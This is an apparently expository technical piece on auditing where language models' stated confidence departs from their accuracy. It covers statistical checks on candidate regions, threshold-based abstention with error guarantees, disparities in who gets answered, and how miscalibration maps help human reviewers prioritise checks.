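A search through marked answers will find regions where a model seems miscalibrated even if its confidence is accurate everywhere. Suppose a model states 80% confidence on 1,000 questions and has an 80% chance of being right on each one. An auditor divides the questions into 50 regions of 20. The average region has 16 right answers, but by chance the worst will have about 12. The model's accuracy there is 60%, so it looks overconfident by 20 points. The best region will usually have 19 or 20 right answers, which makes the model look underconfident by 15 to 20 points.

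Each region was measured correctly. The error comes from picking a region because of its score. If the auditor asks 20 new questions from the worst region, she should expect 16 right answers, the same as in any other region. Methods that learn their regions are even more prone to this error, because they draw the boundaries to fit the graded answers.

Chance also exaggerates how much a model varies from region to region. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that common summaries of the differences between groups come out too high even when the groups are identical, especially when some groups are small. For the variance, they give the exact excess:

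expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance

In the example, the true variance between regions is 0, and the sampling variance of each region's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.2 / 20 = 0.008. The measured accuracies will therefore have a standard deviation of about 9 points. If the auditor had measured a standard deviation of 12 points, she could subtract 0.008 from 0.0144 and estimate the true standard deviation at about 8 points.

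### How many answers a region needs

For an accuracy a measured on n answers, a 95% interval extends about 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n) in each direction. At 70% accuracy, this gives:

| Answers in the region | Interval |
|---|---|
| 20 | ±20 points |
| 100 | ±9 points |
| 400 | ±4.5 points |
| 900 | ±3 points |

If the model states the same confidence throughout the region, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy has a confidence interval as wide as the one for accuracy. Cutting that interval to a third of its width takes nine times as many answers, so mapping 50 separate regions to within 3 points would take about 900 answers per region, or 45,000 in total.

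An auditor can also miss a real gap if her sample is small. Suppose the model's stated confidence is 80% in a region where its accuracy is 70%, and she marks 100 answers. She uses a one-sided test that flags a calibrated region as overconfident at most 2.5% of the time. The test flags this region only if 71 or fewer answers are right, so it misses the gap more than a third of the time.

If she tests 200 well-calibrated regions this way, she will flag about five by chance. If there are also ten regions with a true gap of 10 points, she will detect about six of them, so well over a third of all her flags will be false.

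### Five checks on a candidate region

The most useful check is to fix the boundary of the region and then grade new answers inside it. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy will shrink to around zero in a false region, and an exaggerated gap will shrink towards its real size. The auditor should report the gap from the new answers only. If she redraws the boundary after seeing them, she needs another set of new answers.

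She can also shuffle the marks among the answers and rerun the search. Shuffling removes any pattern linking questions to right answers, so any regions the search still finds are ones it can produce without such a pattern. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar did this 20 times for each of six pairs of models and datasets, shuffling only the data used to find the regions. The table shows how far the worst region's calibration error exceeded the overall error on unshuffled test answers. Confidence is again token probability.

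| Dataset and model | Excess error, real marks | Excess error, shuffled marks |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Ministral-3-14B | 0.117 | 0.000 |
| HH-RLHF, Ministral-3-3B | 0.049 | 0.000 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.083 | 0.040 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen3-8B | 0.135 | 0.063 |
| MMLU, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.124 | 0.025 |
| MedMCQA, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.084 | 0.000 |

The real marks gave a larger excess every time, which is good evidence that the regions are not just noise. But for Qwen3-8B, the shuffled marks gave an excess of 0.063, above the 0.06 threshold used to select the 18 pairs described earlier. An excess of that size is therefore not enough by itself to establish a region.

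Part of the excess after shuffling probably comes from how they shuffled. Mixing marks across all confidence levels breaks the link between confidence and accuracy, so high-confidence answers look overconfident and low-confidence answers look underconfident. The search can then find regions just by separating high confidence from low. An auditor can avoid this by shuffling marks only among answers with the same stated confidence.

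Repeating the search from different random starting points shows whether the regions depend on where the search began. In the same six pairs, the estimated gaps from different runs had correlations of 0.81 to 0.98. Different runs placed 79% to 91% of test questions on the same side, overconfident or underconfident, depending on the pair. Repetition can't reveal noise in the marks, because every run uses the same answers, so a chance cluster of wrong ones will keep reappearing.

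A bootstrap interval estimates the uncertainty in a region's measured gap. The auditor draws a new sample of the same size from the marked answers, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gap. She does this many times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar obtained an interval of 0.113 to 0.136 for the excess error. They kept the regions fixed while resampling, and they note that the interval leaves out the uncertainty from learning and choosing the regions.

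Bootstrap intervals can be misleading in small regions. The region of about eight questions for Gemma-3-1B on MMLU-Pro has an interval of 0.069 to 0.148, which looks precise for so few answers. If all eight answers were wrong, every resample would also contain only wrong answers, and the interval would leave out most of the uncertainty. Bootstrapping the variation between regions also adds a second layer of noise. In the example of 50 identical regions, the resampled maps would have a standard deviation of about 12 points, even though the true figure is zero. Lum and colleagues provide an estimator that corrects for both layers. On a standard dataset about adult incomes, differences between groups that were statistically significant under the usual measures were no longer significant with this estimator.

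The last check corrects for the number of regions tested. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of flags that are false. The auditor calculates a p-value for each region, which is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the region were sound, and sorts them from smallest to largest. With 210 regions and a limit of 10%, she compares the k-th smallest p-value with k × 0.10/210. She finds the largest k for which the p-value is below this threshold and flags the regions with the k smallest p-values.

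This makes small regions much harder to flag. At a stated confidence of 80%, a region with 70 right answers out of 100 has a p-value of about 0.011, so it passes only if at least 24 regions do. A region with 280 right answers out of 400 has the same accuracy, but its p-value is about one in a million, so it passes easily.

In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) distinguish flagging bad groups from certifying good ones. They demonstrated flagging on COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. They flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average, and limited the expected share of wrong flags to 10%. A tolerance like this also makes sense when testing for gaps between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, because with enough answers even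 a one-point gap becomes statistically significant.

Certification needs a stricter guarantee, because wrongly declaring a group safe usually does more harm than wrongly flagging it. Cherian and Candès therefore calculate bounds that hold for all groups at once. They resample the data repeatedly and, each time, record the largest deviation across the groups, adjusted for group size. They then use these values to set the margin of error. In one artificial example with 1,275 overlapping groups, they could say with 95% confidence that a method meant to be right 90% of the time was right at least 80.2% of the time in every group of a certain width. Their framework accepts almost any measure of performance, so an auditor could use the residual, with a target of zero.

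### Testing the search on planted failures

These checks can expose false regions, but they can't measure how many real ones the search missed. Measuring that requires a model whose weak spots are already known. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) built models with known weak spots. They generated simple pictures of shapes and trained classifiers to detect whether a picture contained a square. For each model, they chose one to three kinds of picture, such as those with a particular combination of colors and textures, and mislabeled them during training. The classifiers were then about 99% accurate on other pictures and almost always wrong on the chosen ones.

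Plumb and colleagues ran four search methods on 100 such setups. A returned group counted as a true discovery if at least 80% of its pictures came from one planted blind spot. A blind spot counted as found if such groups together covered at least 80% of it. They repeated the test with photographs of everyday scenes and lowered both thresholds to 50%.

| Method | Blind spots found, artificial pictures | False groups, artificial pictures | Blind spots found, photographs |
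|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

Even PlaneSpot, the paper's own method, missed about half of the planted blind spots in photographs. All the methods did worse when a model had more blind spots, and many of the failures came from merging several blind spots into one group. Merging would be especially harmful in a miscalibration map, because overconfidence in one region and underconfidence in another would cancel out.

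The low rates of false groups are not very reassuring, because accuracy outside the blind spots was 99%, which left hardly any stray errors to form false groups. A chatbot that is right 80% of the time makes errors everywhere, and a confidence gap of 10 points is much smaller than a drop in accuracy from 99% to nearly zero. For photographs, Plumb and colleagues could not calculate the rate of false groups, because a group that matched no planted blind spot might have been a real one that occurred naturally.

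An auditor can run a similar test on her own data. She could add 10 points to the recorded confidence on every question about antibiotics and see whether the search returns those questions. If it doesn't, its failure to find other gaps of that size is weak evidence that none exist.

### When the name is broader than the region

A region can pass all these checks and still have a misleading name. Suppose 200 of the drug questions mention blood thinners, and the model states 80% confidence on them and gets 160 right. A search returns 30 of these questions, of which the model got only 12 right. Since all 30 mention blood thinners, the auditor names the region "blood thinners" and reports a gap of +40 points, even though the gap across all 200 blood thinner questions is zero.

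The 30 questions may be an unlucky selection, or they may share something narrower, such as asking about herbal remedies. To find out, the auditor needs to measure the gap on two sets of new questions, one that the search's rule assigns to the region and one that fits the region's name. If the gap appears only in the first set, the region is real but its name is wrong.

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how often people draw the right conclusion from such groups. The study used a model that detects objects in photographs and covered five objects: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object, Domino and PlaneSpot each returned four groups of photographs in which the model often missed the object. The baseline was four random selections of missed photographs per object. Fifteen computer science students with some training in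 machine learning each saw 20 photographs from each of 12 groups. For every group, they described the kind of photograph on which they thought the model did badly. This produced 180 descriptions, three for each of the 60 groups.

The researchers then looked for photographs that matched each description, whether or not the model had failed on them. They called a description correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 points lower than on photographs of the object in general. They found enough matching photographs, at least 15, for 136 descriptions.

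| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Photographs matching the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. With 15 photographs, the measured accuracy can easily be off by 20 points. The researchers used the image-and-text model CLIP to find matching photographs, which may have given Domino an advantage because it also uses CLIP to form its groups.

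How well a description fitted the group was almost unrelated to whether it was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched, 60% of descriptions were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot groups. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because the methods are designed to return groups with many errors, so they may pick the failures out of a category on which the model does well overall. In an example from Plumb and colleagues, a model is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people, but a search returns only the other 10%. Every photograph in the group shows zebras with people, so a viewer would wrongly conclude that the model always fails on them.

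The three students also often described the same group differently. Their descriptions were all equivalent for only a quarter of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, and all different for 30% of the groups. *HiBug2* (2025) cites this kind of disagreement as one reason the field has no standard way to evaluate such methods.

Newer methods do not necessarily solve the naming problem. *CB-SLICE* (2026) scores each group by the share of its examples that come from a single known weak spot, and gives less priority to whether the group covers the whole weak spot. It argues that small, uniform groups are more useful for repairing a model. That is reasonable for repairs, but a warning to users about "blood thinners" has to be accurate for all questions about blood thinners.

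### Collecting every question that fits the name

Checking a region's name requires finding every question the name covers, and keyword searches can miss many of them. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) reports that in a set of hotel reviews, searching for the word "location" found only 6% of the comments about location, and a longer pattern with terms such as "walk" and "close to" found 65%. The paper presents SemSlicer, a tool that uses language models instead of keywords.

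SemSlicer turns a word or phrase, such as "Muslim", into a yes-or-no question about whether a text is related to it. In its most accurate automatic setup, it picks eight varied texts from the dataset and has GPT-4 Turbo answer the question for each. A smaller, cheaper model then uses these answered texts as examples to label the whole dataset. A person can also edit the question before the labeling starts.

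Yang and colleagues tested the tool on 26 known categories in four datasets. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of collected texts that belong in the category with the share of the category that the tool collected. The average was 72% for the best automatic setup and 76% with a person's help. Labeling 6,000 texts for one category cost about $1.70 automatically, versus an estimated $432 for paid human labelers. Scores varied widely between categories. In online comments, the automatic setup scored 30% for "male" and 79% for "white", although some of the apparent errors came from the human labels. Of 40 texts that the tool seemed to have wrongly included in four low-scoring categories, the researchers judged that 24 belonged there.

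Even imperfect collections were good enough to find weak categories. The tested model was significantly less accurate on seven of the 26 categories than on the whole dataset. SemSlicer's collections revealed all seven and wrongly flagged one other. For a miscalibration map, texts collected by mistake will usually make the measured gap smaller. If only 70% of the collected questions belong to a region with a gap of +20 points and the rest have no gap, the measured gap will be +14. The auditor should therefore check a sample of the collected questions by hand before concluding that a gap is small.

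The collection can also show that the auditor chose the wrong concept. A researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender and got many that only contained gendered pronouns. The researcher wanted texts about power imbalances between men and women, and got much better results after changing the phrase to "power imbalance". But an auditor who changes a description after seeing the gaps has started a new search and needs new answers to confirm it.

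### Why no map can guarantee every answer

Even when a region is confirmed and correctly named, the result is only an average over the questions in it. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) examines how much more can be guaranteed without assumptions about how outcomes depend on inputs. In its example, a doctor gives each patient a range for how much a treatment will lower their blood pressure. Standard methods can ensure that 95% of these ranges contain the actual change across all patients, but the ranges could still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right more often for older patients.

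Earlier work proved that a 95% guarantee for every individual would require ranges of infinite average length, except for inputs that recur exactly. Barber and colleagues therefore considered a weaker guarantee of 95% accuracy in every possible subgroup that contains at least 10% of patients. A crude way to achieve this is to make the ranges wide enough to be right 99.5% of the time overall. Even if all the errors fell in one such subgroup, they would affect at most 5% of its members (0.5% / 10%). Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better.

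For answers that are simply right or wrong, Barber gives a limit that can be calculated. Suppose that no question ever repeats and the model has exactly an 80% chance of being right on each one. The auditor wants a 95% interval for that chance on a new question, and wants the method to be valid whatever the data are like. If t is the smaller of the chances of being right and wrong, here 0.2, the average width of the interval must be at least

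1 − 0.05 / (2t) = 1 − 0.05 / 0.4 = 0.875

The interval must therefore cover almost 88 points on average, and more marked answers won't make it narrower, because the auditor sees each question only once. She would get the same kind of data if the model were always right on 80% of questions and always wrong on the other 20%, with no visible pattern separating them. An interval that is valid in both cases has to allow for chances of 0% and 100%.

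Repeated questions make the problem easier. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) shows that the intervals can shrink if the number of possible questions is much smaller than the square of the number of marked answers, but not if it is much larger. With 1,000 marked answers, the threshold is around a million questions. A help line with a fixed menu of questions could be well below that, but an open chatbot will be far above it.

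For an open chatbot, the auditor must give up some generality. She can assume that similar questions have similar gaps, as the miscalibration field does, or ask for guarantees only in a limited set of regions. Barber and colleagues show that the second approach can work for their prediction ranges, for example when each group contains the patients within some distance of a given patient. The more complex the set of groups, the wider the ranges may have to be.

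## Deciding which answers to withhold

Once an auditor has confirmed where a model is overconfident, she can use the gaps between its confidence and its accuracy to decide which answers users should see. In selective prediction, a system answers some questions and declines the rest or refers them to a person. Usually, the system shows an answer if its confidence meets a set threshold and withholds it otherwise.

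Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Neither means much without the other. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, against 8% for the second, but right answers to only about 5%, against 72%. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing what to withhold, because the second might also be right 99% of the time if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident.

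Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises selective risk too. The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk at every level of coverage. The area under it is the average risk over those levels, so a smaller area is better. For a given set of answers, the curve depends only on how confidence ranks them.

### The drug questions with a target error of 10%

Suppose the pharmacist will accept errors in at most 10% of the answers she sees. The invented model's stated confidence is 80% on all 1,000 drug questions, so a threshold on stated confidence would show her either all the answers or none. The map lowers confidence to 70% on interaction questions and raises it to 90% on name questions. A threshold of 85% then withholds the interaction answers and shows her the name answers.

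| Rule | Answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, threshold of 80% or lower | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% |
| Stated confidence, threshold above 80% | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined |
| Confidence corrected by topic, threshold of 85% | 500 | 50 | 50% | 10% |

The drawback is that the system withholds 350 right answers about interactions along with the 150 wrong ones. The area under the curve falls from 0.20, the value for a random order, to 0.13. A single-curve correction can't achieve this because it can't separate answers with the same stated confidence, as *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) also notes.

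Real models come close to this extreme. In Dai and Wang's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro was wrong on about a fifth of the many answers it gave at 100% confidence, so no confidence threshold could bring its error rate below that. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to solve this in training by rewarding a model for spreading its confidence over more values.

### Ranking and calibration

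To answer the best half of the drug questions, the system only has to rank name questions above interaction questions. It could assign 30% confidence to name questions and 20% to interaction questions, which would be badly calibrated, and still pick the right 500. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a confidence estimator that assigns 75% to every right answer and 25% to every wrong one. Its calibration error is 0.25, but it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. The invented model's constant 80% is calibrated overall but gives the system no way to rank the questions.

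Calibration matters when the threshold comes from costs. Suppose a right answer is worth one point to the pharmacist, a wrong one costs her three, and a withheld one is worth nothing. Showing an answer pays only if its chance of being right is above

cost of a wrong answer / (value of a right answer + cost of a wrong answer) = 3 / (1 + 3) = 75%.

The stated 80% is above this threshold, so a system that relies on it shows all 1,000 answers and earns 800 − 600 = 200 points. With the map, the system shows only the name questions and earns 450 − 150 = 300 points. Good ranking doesn't prevent such mistakes. If the scoring set the threshold at 90%, a system using the estimator that gives 75% to every right answer would withhold all of them.

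Correcting stated confidence with a single rising curve keeps the answers in the same order. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) proves that such a correction leaves the same threshold rules available, apart from ties, and *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) makes the same point about temperature scaling. These corrections can improve decisions that weigh how bad each outcome would be, but they can't improve the risk–coverage curve.

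Correcting confidence by region can change how answers rank, and therefore which ones are withheld. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) proves that poor ranking adds little error if no predictor that sees the inputs can forecast the model's losses much better than the model's own confidence does. This gives a way to tell whether the ranking has room to improve. If a map of the regions forecasts the losses on new answers clearly better than the model's confidence does, the system is probably withholding answers to some of the wrong questions.

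### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

An auditor could pick the threshold that gave 10% errors on her marked answers, but it may owe that result partly to luck. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a safer procedure:

1. Fix a list of K candidate thresholds before looking at the marks.
2. For each candidate, count the answers it would admit and the errors among them.
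3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate, allowing a chance of at most δ/K that the bound is too low.
4. Among the candidates whose bound is within the target, choose the one that admits the most answers. If there are none, report that the target is unattainable.

Dividing δ by K keeps the chance that any of the K bounds is too low at or below δ, which is often set at 5%. The confidence score only needs to rank answers, because the marked answers supply the error rates. The guarantee also requires future questions to come from the same source as the questions whose answers were marked.

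The bound in step 3 can be the highest error rate that would still produce as few errors as the auditor found, or fewer, with at least the allowed probability. For 50 errors in 500 name questions, with one candidate threshold and δ at 5%, the bound is about 12.5%. The auditor measured an error rate of 10%, but she could guarantee that rate for new questions only if she had found 38 errors or fewer.

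Dong and Shinnou tested the procedure on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and measured confidence by how much the meaning varied across ten sampled answers. Qwen2.5-7B got 21% of the questions wrong. With a target error rate of 10%, it answered 77% of the questions with an average error of 9.2%, and with a target of 5%, it answered 57% with an error of 4.3%. Vicuna-7B got 41% wrong, and the procedure never found an acceptable threshold for the 5% target in 100 random splits of the data. The proof doesn't fully cover these experiments, because Dong and Shinnou tried every observed score as a threshold and did not divide δ by the number tried.

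### A threshold for each region

Even when the whole set is guaranteed to meet the target, the error rate in one region can still exceed it. In the earlier example, the model was wrong on 5% of the name questions in English and 15% of those in Spanish. Together they meet the 10% target, but a pharmacist who asks in Spanish gets more wrong answers than the target allows. If the target has to hold in every region, the system can answer only the 250 name questions in English.

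To guarantee this, the auditor runs the procedure separately in each region and divides δ among the regions. Small regions then become hard to approve. Even if a threshold admits no errors, a single region needs 29 admitted answers to guarantee an error rate of at most 10% with δ at 5%. Each region needs 44 if there are five regions, and 66 if there are 50.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, describe a system that first checks an answer against the threshold for its narrowest region. If that region has no approved threshold, or the answer fails it, the system tries the next broader region, and so on up to the whole set. Many of the easier answers pass in the narrow regions, so the auditor sets each broader threshold using only the answers left over.

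The experiment used three small models and ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 science questions. Each model's confidence was the token probability of the option it chose, and the regions were three levels of difficulty. The target was an error rate of at most 10%, with δ at 5%, and the test was repeated on 500 random splits. A split counted as a violation if the error rate on its test half exceeded 10%.

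| Model | Rule | Coverage | Selective risk | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | One threshold | 85% | 7.0% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B | Hierarchical | 48% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | One threshold | 70% | 6.7% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hierarchical | 48% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | One threshold | 29% | 5.4% | 9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Hierarchical | 8% | 2.5% | 3% |

The single threshold missed the target more often than the permitted 5% of the time. Salem and colleagues attribute this to having only about 586 answers to set the threshold with. It probably also happened because they chose from 100 candidate thresholds without correcting for the search, and because the error rate on the test half varies by chance.

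On the harder MMLU-Pro, Qwen and Gemma answered almost no questions under either rule. Llama answered 9% with a single threshold and 3% with the hierarchical method, which still exceeded the target by 1.4 points in its worst region.

The hierarchical method's advantage on ARC-Challenge comes mostly from answering fewer questions. When Salem and colleagues set a single threshold to give the same coverage, it limited errors at the worst difficulty level about equally well. For Qwen, the error rate at that level exceeded 10% in 1% of splits under both rules. But the single threshold's coverage was copied from the hierarchical method, which finds a safe level by itself.

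We can learn little from this comparison about regions such as drug topics. Salem and colleagues defined the difficulty levels by dividing the questions into thirds by token probability, which they also used as the confidence score, so knowing the level adds nothing to the score. The map of drug questions helps because topic provides information that the stated 80% does not. In a further test, Salem and colleagues defined difficulty using a different model's score and raised the share of hard questions from a third to a half. The single threshold then missed the target in 31% to 39% of splits, compared with 2% to 7% for separate thresholds, though the researchers did not equalize coverage in that test.

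### Choosing the confidence signal by region

Regions may need different confidence signals as well as different thresholds. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compares five small open models' true-or-false checks of their own answers with the likelihood of those answers, averaged over their tokens.

The self-check helped Qwen2.5-7B a great deal on ARC-Challenge. The model got 40% of the questions wrong. Withholding the fifth of answers with the lowest likelihood reduced the error rate only to 36.9%, while withholding the fifth with the lowest self-check score reduced it to 27.1%. At an error rate of 10%, the share of questions the model could answer rose from 1% to 46%. But the calibration error also rose, from 0.17 to 0.24, so the self-check would be a poor guide for decisions that weigh the harm of a wrong answer against the harm of withholding a correct one.

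The self-check was much less dependable on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Qwen2.5-7B's error at 80% coverage fell only from 0.444 to 0.395. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one was 0.61 with likelihood and either 0.62 or 0.55 with the self-check, depending on its wording. For TinyLlama-1.1B, that chance fell from 0.56 with likelihood to 0.36 with the self-check. Below 0.5, a signal tends to rank wrong answers above right ones, so a threshold would tend to withhold right answers first.

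Even the ARC result looks strong partly because it was compared with a weak baseline. Adding up the token log-probabilities instead of averaging them gave Qwen2.5-7B an error of 0.235 at 80% coverage, without asking the model a second question. Some of that improvement may come from better answers, because this method also changes which option the model chooses. In each region, an auditor can compare signals on marked answers and use the one with the lowest risk at the coverage she needs. She then has to set a separate threshold for each signal, since 0.9 on one scale may not mean the same as 0.9 on another.

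### Who gets fewer answers, and who gets worse ones

Withholding answers can also widen the gaps in a model's accuracy between groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five image and text datasets. Average accuracy rose as the classifiers answered fewer cases, but accuracy for the worst group rose little or fell. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, answering only half the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. On CelebA, where the classifier identified hair color in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell.

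These datasets contain misleading clues, such as gender in the test of hair color. A classifier that relies on the clue will be confident and wrong about people who don't fit it, so those errors stay above the threshold. Such groups are overconfident regions, and a regional correction could lower the classifier's confidence on them below the threshold. Jones and colleagues instead trained classifiers to be about equally accurate across groups. Withholding then improved accuracy in every group, but their method requires group labels during training.

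*The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) also examined how often each group gets an answer, using three models that classify images by comparing them with text descriptions. The coverage gap is the percentage of all images that a model answers minus the percentage it answers in the group with the lowest coverage. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds against land or water backgrounds, one threshold was set so that about 80% of images got an answer. When confidence was measured as the margin between the two highest class scores, the gap was 13 to 22 points. Using only the highest score cut the gap to between 4 and 6 points but raised the overall error rate by about 2 points.

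On NICO++, which shows everyday objects in six kinds of setting, the same change raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points, and for one model it did not shrink the coverage gap. Sahoo and colleagues also compared each score with a margin mixed with random numbers. Random withholding affects all groups alike, so enough noise always evens out coverage, but it lets more errors through. For OpenAI's CLIP on NICO++, the highest score did no better than the noisy margin. An auditor who finds a signal with more equal coverage should run the same comparison before adopting it.

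Equal coverage may also be the wrong goal. Sahoo and colleagues prove that groups have equal coverage at every threshold only if confidence is independent of group. Confidence that is calibrated within each group can't meet that condition when the groups differ in accuracy. In the drug example, enforcing the 10% target in every region gives English speakers answers to half of their questions and Spanish speakers none. Answering the name questions in both languages equalizes coverage, but Spanish speakers then get three times as many wrong answers. Someone still has to choose between these policies, and the map shows the size of the trade-off.

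*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that models tend to be less certain about under-represented groups, so withholding uncertain predictions can widen existing disparities. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that researchers usually check fairness only for broad groups and miss differences between small ones. Guarantees add to the disadvantage of groups with little data, because such groups may have too few marked answers to qualify for their own thresholds. In an audit of five regions, a region with 40 marked answers would fail to qualify even if all 40 were right. The worst-region measure used by Salem and colleagues leaves out regions where the system answers nothing, so it doesn't reveal this problem. An auditor should therefore report coverage alongside the error rate in every region.

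### Models trained to abstain

Developers can train a model to decline questions it would probably get wrong, instead of applying a threshold afterwards. TruthRL, one such method, gives the model +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues compared it with thresholds on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. They set each threshold so that the model using it answered the same share of questions as the model trained with TruthRL.

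When they applied thresholds to the models as they were before this training, TruthRL did better. Its average error was 26.9%, compared with 31.3% for a threshold on the variation in meaning among sampled answers. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues split selective risk into parts:

selective risk = r / c − A − D × (1 − c) / c

Here r is the original error rate and c is coverage. A is the number of answers that training corrected minus the number it made wrong, all divided by the number of questions answered. D is the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong. With the map of drug questions, r is 0.2, c is 0.5, A is 0 and D is 150/500 = 0.3, so the risk is 0.4 − 0 − 0.3 = 0.1. If training had also corrected 25 of the 50 wrong name answers, A would be 25/500 = 0.05 and the risk would fall to 0.05, even though the system would withhold the same questions.

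TruthRL and the threshold worked almost equally well for choosing which answers to withhold, with an average D of 84.3% and 84.6% respectively. TruthRL's advantage came from better answers, which contributed 5 points. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the models for accuracy alone and added a threshold afterwards, using a probe on the model's activations. This combination had a lower error than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons and was 1.5 points better on average. The gain came from the reasoning model Qwen3-8B, on which the combination was 5 points better. TruthRL was 0.3 points better on the other two models. None of these thresholds used confidence that the model stated in numbers or words.

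A threshold is also easier to adjust. Retraining with three different rewards for declining changed TruthRL's coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine combinations of model and question set, which makes it hard to use retraining to set a strict limit for drug interactions and a looser one for drug names. An auditor can add regional thresholds to a model that already declines questions, but these can only reduce its coverage further, because the model has produced no answers to the questions it declined.

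## What the map gives a human overseer

When a system withholds an answer, the question usually goes to a person with limited time. A miscalibration map can help that person choose which answers to check. An organization can also use the map to teach staff when to rely on the model, or to decide where to deploy it.

### Choosing which answers to review

Suppose a pharmacist has time to check 200 of the model's 1,000 answers about drugs. The model states 80% confidence in every answer, so its confidence can't be used to rank them. The map can, and it ranks them better when it also separates questions by language, because the model got only 62% of the Spanish questions about drug interactions right.

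| How she picks 200 answers | Errors she finds | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 40 | 160 |
| Interaction questions | 60 | 140 |
| Interaction questions in Spanish | 76 | 124 |

The overseer should start with the answers that have the lowest corrected confidence, rather than those with the largest gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The veterinary questions have no gap, but at 40% accuracy, about 120 of 200 answers would be wrong. Ranking by stated confidence would already put them first. The map helps only where stated confidence ranks answers incorrectly or, as with the drug questions, doesn't rank them at all.

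The time each check takes also matters. If an interaction takes three times as long to check as a name, she finds errors equally fast in both topics, because the 30% error rate for interactions is three times the 10% rate for names. She should also keep checking a few name answers, or she won't find out if the map becomes wrong about them. Spending 20 of the 200 checks on names lowers the expected number of errors found from 60 to 56.

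A map with two topics is still a weak guide to individual answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example in which a well-calibrated signal can cut the error rate from 25% to 5% only by discarding more than half of the valid answers. On the drug questions, the chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one, with ties counting as half, is 0.50 for stated confidence and 0.66 for the map by topic. The same paper cites an average of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task for a signal based on how much repeated answers vary in meaning.

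Passing doubtful answers to a larger model is cheaper than passing them to a person, but it can be less accurate than using a single model throughout. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, simulated a system that passed a question to a larger model whenever a smaller model's repeated answers disagreed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the system got at most 36% right. The mid-sized GPT-4.1 mini got 40% right when used for every question, and the larger GPT-4.1 got 33%.

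### What readers can tell from an answer

People need a guide like this because they can learn little from the text of an answer about whether it is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran experiments in which 301 people read questions with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a model from the GPT-4o family answered trivia questions.

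With ordinary explanations, participants rated a right answer above a wrong one about 59% to 60% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The models' own confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. This confidence came from the token probability for multiple-choice questions and the true-or-false check for trivia, so the experiment did not test stated confidence.

In a second experiment, explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure" and came in three lengths. Participants were more confident when the wording was more certain and when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's confidence. With these responses, participants were better at judging whether the model's answers were right, but their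 own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate.

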